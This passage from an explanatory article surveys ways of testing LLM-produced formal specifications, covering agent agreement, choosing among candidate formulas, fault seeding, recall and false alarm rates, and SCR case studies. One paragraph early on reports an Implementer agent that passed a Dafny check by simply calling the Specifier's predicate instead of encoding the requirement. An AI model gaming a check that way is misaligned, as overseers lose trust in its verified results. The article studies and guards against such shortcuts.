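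| Specifier | Implementer | Agreed | Contradicted each other | One missed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 luna | GPT-5.4 mini | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% |

The percentages exclude documents for which an agent produced nothing usable. Some contradictions were small, such as "older than 18" against "18 or older". Others were reversals, as when one agent required patients to be at least 18 and the other required them to be under 18.

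The Specifier always had instructions to read the text literally, and the Implementer always had instructions to work out what the trial's designers intended. Swapping the models therefore also swapped their reading instructions, so the experiment can't show that the weaker model, GPT-4.1 nano, makes an adequate Specifier but a poor Implementer. It also can't show that newer models agree less, because the newest pair may have disagreed more by following their different instructions more closely. Even the 59.3% agreement between two runs of one model compares two styles of reading, so it probably understates how often the model would agree with itself under the same instructions.

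Agreement also fell as the number of conditions grew. Two runs of GPT-4.1 mini agreed on 79% of documents with one to three conditions, 53% of those with four to seven, and 15% of those with eight or more. Some decline is expected, because a single difference breaks the match. For long requirements, it therefore makes sense to compare conditions one by one, so the expert can see which ones caused the mismatch.

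Formalizations can also count as matching when only part of their content was compared. In one document that counted as agreement, the agents had used different names for the same measure of sleep apnoea, so the comparison covered only their limits on body mass index. The study also had no reference answers, so its results don't show how many of the agreed formalizations were right.

In one case, the agents passed the check without agreeing on anything. The Implementer, GPT-4.1 nano, had found no numerical thresholds in the text, so it wrote a program that called the Specifier's predicate and returned the result. Dafny approved the program because a predicate always gives the same answer as itself. Without this case, that pair's agreement rate falls from 14.3% to 13.2%. Searching the program for the predicate's name exposed the shortcut, but would miss a less direct copy. It would be safer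 to hide the predicate from the Implementer until the program is finished.

### Choosing between formulas that disagree

When formulas disagree, choosing the most common one ignores how they are related. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, show that this can select a wrong formula, using rules for the safe configuration of Amazon's cloud services. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote several candidate formulas for each of 64 rules. For 44 rules, all the candidates were equivalent. For the other 20, Acar and Goldweber compared several ways of choosing one. They judged the choices by deploying configurations that obeyed or broke the rule and observing what Amazon's systems allowed. The formula from the largest group of equivalent candidates was too weak for five of the 20 rules.

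One of these rules requires logging for all the methods of a web interface, where a method is a type of request the interface accepts. The ten candidates fell into groups of four, three, two and one. The group of four required logging for any methods that exist, so an interface with no methods satisfied it. The group of three also required at least one method to exist. Amazon treats an interface with no logging as a violation, so the group of three was right, but the vote chose the formula that accepts this violation. That formula holds vacuously when there are no methods, just as a proof about the valve is vacuous when the pressure never rises.

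Acar and Goldweber instead order the candidates by strength, using a solver to find which ones imply which. Their program starts with the strongest candidates and works toward weaker ones. At each step, it repeatedly asks a language model whether the situations that only the weaker candidate would allow comply with the rule, and it moves to that candidate only if most of the answers are "yes". A mistaken "no" leaves the formula stronger than necessary. Only a mistaken "yes" can make it too weak, provided that the starting candidate was strong enough.

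| Way of choosing | Right | Too strong | Too weak | Rejected all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Model judges each candidate as a whole | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Search by strength | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows used the same model, so the improvement came from asking it about differences instead of whole formulas, but 20 rules is a small sample. In a larger test with 152 statements, Acar and Goldweber found three choices that were too weak because the model had wrongly approved a step. For ten other statements, none of the candidates was strong enough. They inspected only choices that the model had flagged as suspicious, so there may be more errors. The model also wrote the candidates and judged the steps, so it could have misread a statement the same way each time.

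A person can also judge the differences between candidates. For the logging rule, the solver reduced the disagreement to whether an interface may have no methods. Someone who knows the service can answer that without reading a formula. For the 44 rules on which all candidates were equivalent, there was no difference to ask about, so a shared misreading would have gone unnoticed.

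## How is a validation method itself tested?

An experimenter can't count the errors a validation method misses from its results alone. If ten candidate formulas agree because they share the same misreading, for example, comparing them won't reveal the error. To count missed errors, the experimenter has to know beforehand which formulas are wrong, and the simplest way is to put errors in some of them deliberately.

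### Planting errors

This kind of experiment is known as fault seeding. For formalizations it goes like this:

1. Collect formulas that people have good reason to think are right, each with its requirement.
2. Pick some at random and put one error into each, such as a deleted "always", a changed limit or a reversed implication. Keep a list of the altered formulas.
3. Shuffle altered and untouched formulas together and run the check on all of them. Whoever operates the check should not have the list.
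4. Compare the formulas that the check flagged with the list.

Recall is the share of wrong formulas that the check flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct formulas that it flagged. The experiment needs both figures, because a check that flags every formula has perfect recall but also a 100% false alarm rate.

Suppose the experimenter alters 20 of 200 formulas, and the check has 90% recall and a 15% false alarm rate.

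| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 27 | 45 |
| Passed | 2 | 153 | 155 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Using only the formulas that passed reduces the share of wrong ones from 10% to 1.3%, but someone has to review the 45 flagged formulas, 27 of which are correct.

Overall accuracy would be a poor summary of this result. The check classified 171 of the 200 formulas correctly (85.5%), but a check that never flagged anything would have classified 180 correctly (90%).

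A single recall figure can also hide a kind of error that the check consistently misses. If the experimenter deleted "always" from two of the 20 formulas, and the check missed only those two, its recall would still be 90%, even though it can't catch the most common error in LTL. Recall is therefore worth reporting for each kind of error, but this takes many more seeded errors because small samples give rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval for recall is about 70% to 97% when the check catches 18 of 20 errors, and 85% to 93% when it catches 180 of 200.

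### When errors are rarer

If w is the share of all formulas that are wrong, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then the share of flagged formulas that are really wrong is

wr / (wr + (1 − w)f)

The table applies this to 2,000 formulas, with r and f still at 90% and 15%.

| Formulas that are wrong | Wrong ones flagged | Right ones flagged | Share of flagged that are wrong | Share of passed that are wrong |
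|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 | 150 | 86% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 180 | 270 | 40% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 18 | 297 | 6% | 0.1% |

The check is equally good in all three rows, but in the last one an engineer has to examine 315 flagged formulas to find 18 errors. She may stop examining the formulas carefully after the first fifty false alarms. Perfect recall would hardly help, since only 6% of the flagged formulas would actually be wrong. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1.5% would raise that share to 38%.

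Benchmarks usually contain far more errors than a carefully reviewed set of requirements would. In claimcheck's benchmark, for example, 43% of the formal statements are wrong. To work out how likely a flagged statement is to be wrong, a team should take the recall and false alarm rate from the benchmark but estimate w, the share of statements that are wrong, for its own project.

### How the figures can mislead

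Some of the planted errors may be equivalent mutants. If four of the 20 altered formulas were, a perfect check would flag only 16 and seem to have a recall of 80%. A check that flags anything unusual would flag all 20, and its four false alarms would count as correct detections. A solver can remove equivalent mutants of LTL formulas, but no algorithm can recognize every equivalent mutant of a program, so researchers use filters. *AutoReSpec* (2026), which has language models write specifications for Java programs, applies a filter before counting how many altered programs each specification rejects. Dai and colleagues counted an altered program only if it returned a wrong value in at least one test. That rule excludes equivalent mutants, but also faults that the tests never trigger and faults that make the program crash.

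Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Most of the student mistakes that Jovanovic and Sullivan studied differed from the right answer by more than one small change, so a set of single mutations would leave them out. Experimenters can use real mistakes instead. For the contest problems in LiveCodeBench, Dai and colleagues tested specifications against 2,587 faulty programs, of which 1,618 were real submissions that had failed. GPT-5.5 wrote the other 969 by adding a bug to a correct program, and it wrote all 779 faulty programs for HumanEval+. Specifications accepted by voting caught fewer of the faulty programs on LiveCodeBench than on HumanEval+. But the LiveCodeBench tasks are also harder to formalize, so the comparison doesn't show how much harder real errors are to catch.

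Another design uses errors that a language model makes on its own, so nobody has to guess what a realistic error looks like. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements* (2026), a model receives a requirement and a program that violates it, and has to write a specification for checking the program. The model isn't told that the program is wrong. If it describes what the code does instead of what the requirement asks for, it will write a specification that the faulty program satisfies. To guard against this mistake, the researchers first have the model work out the expected behaviour from the requirement alone.

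A judge may also score well by noticing signs of editing, which is why claimcheck's benchmark includes harmless rewrites. Another safeguard is to run the judge on the formulas without their requirements. If it still identifies the incorrect formulas more often than chance, part of its score comes from something other than comparing formulas with requirements.

Tests of agreement need the same kind of control. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) examines the idea that a specification is good if different AI agents build the same thing from it. It calls for a control group of agents with no specification, because agents that share habits may make the same decisions without one. With this control, the results did not support using agreement alone as a measure of quality, at least for current language models. In the valve example, one could tell five models only that a plant has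 a pressure sensor and a relief valve. If all five wrote candidate B, their agreement on B after reading the requirement would be weak evidence about the requirement.

Formulas "believed right" can also be wrong, as about half of the reference specifications in the CLEVER benchmark were. Suppose nine of the 180 untouched formulas had been wrong from the start. A check with 90% recall would flag about eight of them, and the experimenter would miscount these correct detections as false alarms. If the check also flagged 15% of the 171 formulas that are right, its measured false alarm rate would be 19% instead of 15%.

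Using tests in place of a reference formula avoids this problem, but tests cover only some behaviours. To save solver time, Dai and colleagues reduced LiveCodeBench's 7,000 tests to 727, which still detected all 2,587 faulty programs. Lahiri's automatic scores for contracts also depend on a good set of tests. If a language model writes the tests, their quality needs checking too. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) investigates this by having GPT-5 write test cases for a public benchmark of Alloy specifications.

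Simulated users, like the one in the ARTEMIS experiment, never misread a trace, so they make a method look better than it would be with real users. A real user of ARTEMIS would also have to confirm that nothing was lost when the requirement was split into parts. Mendoza and colleagues consider this effort negligible compared with judging the traces. But a user who overlooks a lost condition will then judge traces for an incomplete requirement, and even perfect answers won't restore the condition. A fairer simulation would include wrong answers at the rate real people have been measured to give them.

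Real participants have the opposite drawback if the requirement isn't theirs, as with PICK's crowdworkers. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) reports a study in which 41 unpaid volunteers, recruited through the researchers' networks, audited access rules for cloud services using either the raw text or a summary. They had moderate experience with such rules, but none of their own files were at risk. A study could instead test an engineer on her own requirement by having her accept or reject a set of behaviours before she sees any formula, then scoring the validation method against her answers.

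### An audit that detected 249 of 256 changes

Hall and Eiers (*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, May 2026) tested a tool called VERIMED on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requirements into formulas that shared 85 variables. Hall and Eiers then made 256 altered versions, with four kinds of fault based on reports of dialysis-machine incidents to the US Food and Drug Administration.

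| Kind of fault | Detected |
|---|---|
| An alarm's trigger no longer works | 64 of 64 |
| A change of mode lacks its condition | 63 of 64 |
| A value is wrong | 62 of 64 |
| A limit is wrong | 60 of 64 |
| All | 249 of 256 (97.3%) |

For each altered version, a solver searched for a situation that the altered and original formulas treat differently. "Detected" therefore means only that the two formulas differ, so a correction would also count as a detected fault. For example, if the original formula had an alarm at 33°C where the engineers meant 35°C, changing 33 to 35 would be counted. The solver fails to find a difference only when the formulas are equivalent, so the seven undetected faults were in effect equivalent mutants, and 97.3% is the share of changes that altered a formula's meaning.

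This measures sensitivity to change but not the ability to recognize intent. An engineer checking a new formalization has no trusted formula to compare it with, and if she had one, she could use it instead. Here, even the trusted formulas came from a language model. The main evidence for them was that all 64 passed a round trip, which can miss errors in the first translation. Hall and Eiers note that they did not directly measure whether the formulas match what the requirements mean.

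In a second experiment, the model formalized a deliberately faulty English version of each requirement from scratch. The solver found a difference from the original formula in 63 of 64 cases. In the remaining case, the shared variables couldn't express the change. This shows that the model usually carries a change in wording into the logic.

The same experiment also tested a check that needs no trusted formula. Hall and Eiers put each faulty requirement back among the other 63 and checked whether the set was still consistent. It always was, so the check had a recall of zero. For example, one requirement was that the machine disconnect the patient and sound an alarm if the dialysis fluid fell below 33°C. The faulty version required the opposite, and no other requirement contradicted it.

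Neither experiment has a false alarm rate. Getting one for the second would require formalizing each unchanged requirement again and counting how often the solver found a difference. Hall and Eiers did something close to this to look for ambiguity. They had the model formalize every requirement five times, and for 12 of the 64 the formulas were not all equivalent. For example, two requirements set limits for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it is unclear which limit applies at exactly 200. Some unchanged requirements would therefore probably have raised an alarm, and a few of the 63 detections may be due to formalizing the requirement again rather than to the planted fault.

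The model then reworded the 12 requirements until its formulas agreed. Hall and Eiers intend users to review the new wording, but the experiment measured only whether the formulas agreed. A model that resolved the 200 mL/min case incorrectly every time would have scored just as well.

They also asked a model 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given situation. The model answered 55.4% correctly without feedback and 98.5% correctly when it received a counterexample after each wrong answer. But they used the same formulas to produce the counterexamples and to grade the answers, so an error in a formula would lead the model to a wrong answer that would then be graded as correct.

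### Counting real errors

Researchers can count the real errors that each technique finds in a working project instead of planting errors. The best examples come from SCR (Software Cost Reduction), a method in which engineers write requirements as tables. Each row gives a condition and what the system must do when that condition is true. A program checks that the rows cover every case and that no two rows with different results apply at once.

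Heitmeyer (2003), in *Developing High Assurance Systems*, describes how engineers at the avionics company Rockwell Collins tried the SCR tools on the specification of a flight guidance system. They had already reviewed it extensively, and Steve Miller, one of the engineers, called it "our best effort at producing a correct specification manually". They found 28 more errors, many of them significant:

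- About a third came to light while they were writing the specification in SCR's notation.
- About a third came from the automatic checks for missing and conflicting cases. One let the system enter either of two flight modes, and another left part of the display undefined.
- About a third came from simulating the specified behaviour.

The first group appeared before anyone ran a check, because writing in the notation requires decisions that prose can leave open. A project that has a language model write its formulas may lose much of this benefit, since a model tends to pick one reading and continue.

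In *On the Need for Practical Formal Methods* (1998), Heitmeyer distinguishes simulation, which lets users see whether a specification does what they intended, from consistency checks, model checking and proof, which test it for stated properties. For one attack aircraft, her group built a simulated cockpit so that pilots could judge the specification by operating controls they knew. Experience with the simulator isn't always necessary, though. On a NASA project, a summer intern found a serious error in a specification by experimenting with one.

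The equal thirds don't show how the techniques rank, because each technique could find only the errors that earlier ones had left. Simulation might have found more if it had come first. The counts also come from a single specification, and they can't be used to calculate recall because nobody knows how many errors remained.

Counts like these can still show how much reviewers miss. Two independent teams had checked the requirements for the flight software of the US Navy's A-7 aircraft by hand. In a few minutes, the consistency checker found 17 missing cases in 98 rows of one kind of table and 57 conflicts in 700 rows of another. In one conflict, two rows led to different navigation modes if the Doppler radar came up at a latitude between 70 and 80 degrees and certain other conditions held. Both teams had overlooked this conflict, and few people would think to try that combination of conditions.

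The errors a validation method finds need to be confirmed before they are counted. Heitmeyer's group analysed a contractor's specification for a weapons control panel, which required that a torpedo tube's vent valve not open unless a pressure difference was within safe limits. The specification had more than 250 variables, too many for a model checker, so the group reduced it to 55. The model checker found a violation in the reduced version, but the simplification could have caused it. The group therefore replayed the same inputs on the full specification in the simulator, and the violation occurred there too.

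A fairer comparison gives two techniques the same material. Rockwell Collins' *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* (2012) describes a project in which one team tested part of a drone's flight control system while another checked it with a model checker. The model-checking team found 12 errors with 40% of the total effort, and the testing team found none with 60%. But the model checker compared the design with 62 formal properties, so the result applies only to finding errors in a design once the properties exist.

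Seeding and counting can also be combined to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the flight guidance engineers had planted 20 errors before the simulation, and the simulation had exposed 18 of them along with nine real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the simulation found about 90% of them, so roughly one is left, and more are left if real errors are harder to find.

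### What each method was tested on

In the table, "none" under ground truth means that nobody had a list of right answers, so researchers could count findings but not misses. Most studies by companies are like this. The studies that could measure misses mostly used puzzles, textbook programs or other people's requirements. None of them tested experts on formalizations of their own requirements.

| Method | Tested on | Who or what judged | Ground truth |
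|---|---|---|---|
| Reading temporal formulas | Rules for a robot game | 62 people, then 55 others | Whether plans that obey the rules win |
| Reading sentence templates (HanforPL) | 17 templates with timing diagrams | 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers | The language's formal definition |
| Reading summaries of access rules | Cloud access policies | 41 students and software engineers | What each policy permits |
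| Back-translation (claimcheck) | 3,234 pairs of requirement and formal statement | Language models | Labels, mostly from planted changes |
| Matching phrases to parts of a formula (nl2spec) | 36 difficult requirements | The researchers | Formulas intended by the experts who wrote the requirements |
| Matching clauses and running tests (Monty) | Statements about Java methods | Language models and a simulated user | Formulas known to be correct |
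| Round trip | 227 traffic and wildlife rules | Language models and a solver | Another model's comparison, and one researcher's reading of 25 rules |
| Examples that split the candidates (ARTEMIS) | 218 engineering requirements | A simulated user | Experts' formulas |
| Examples with votes (PICK) | Ten small tasks in three languages | Crowdworkers, 50 per group | The researchers' answers |
| Single mutations of a formula | Students' wrong Alloy formulas | A solver | The exercises' correct answers |
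| Vacuity checks | New hardware designs at IBM | IBM's engineers | None |
| Consistency over time (Hanfor) | 1,833 automotive requirements | Bosch | None |
| Realizability (FRET) | 117 formalizations for a robot that helps people dress | The researchers | None |
| Tables, automatic checks and simulation (SCR) | A flight guidance specification | Rockwell Collins' engineers | None |
| Proving tests (IronSpec) | 14 specifications, six from real systems | The researchers | Confirmation by the systems' authors |
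| Random tests | 350 benchmark entries | Software | Expected outputs |
| Tests from programming contests | 581 problems | Software | The contest website's verdicts |
| Tests written by GPT-5 | Alloy specifications | GPT-5 | A public benchmark |
| Breaking the program (FAST) | A payment system and an encryption library | A verifier and the projects' own tests | The researchers' inspection |
| Comparing independent work by people | 27 missile-defence programs, not formulas | Software | A heavily tested reference program |
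| Voting and contrapuntal languages | 336 programming tasks | A solver | Right outputs, and wrong ones from faulty programs |
| Comparing two agents' readings | 96 clinical-trial documents | A verifier | None |
| Searching candidates by strength | 20 disputed rules for cloud services | A language model | What the deployed services allowed |
| Comparing altered formulas with originals (VERIMED) | 256 changes to 64 dialysis requirements | A solver | A language model's own formulas |
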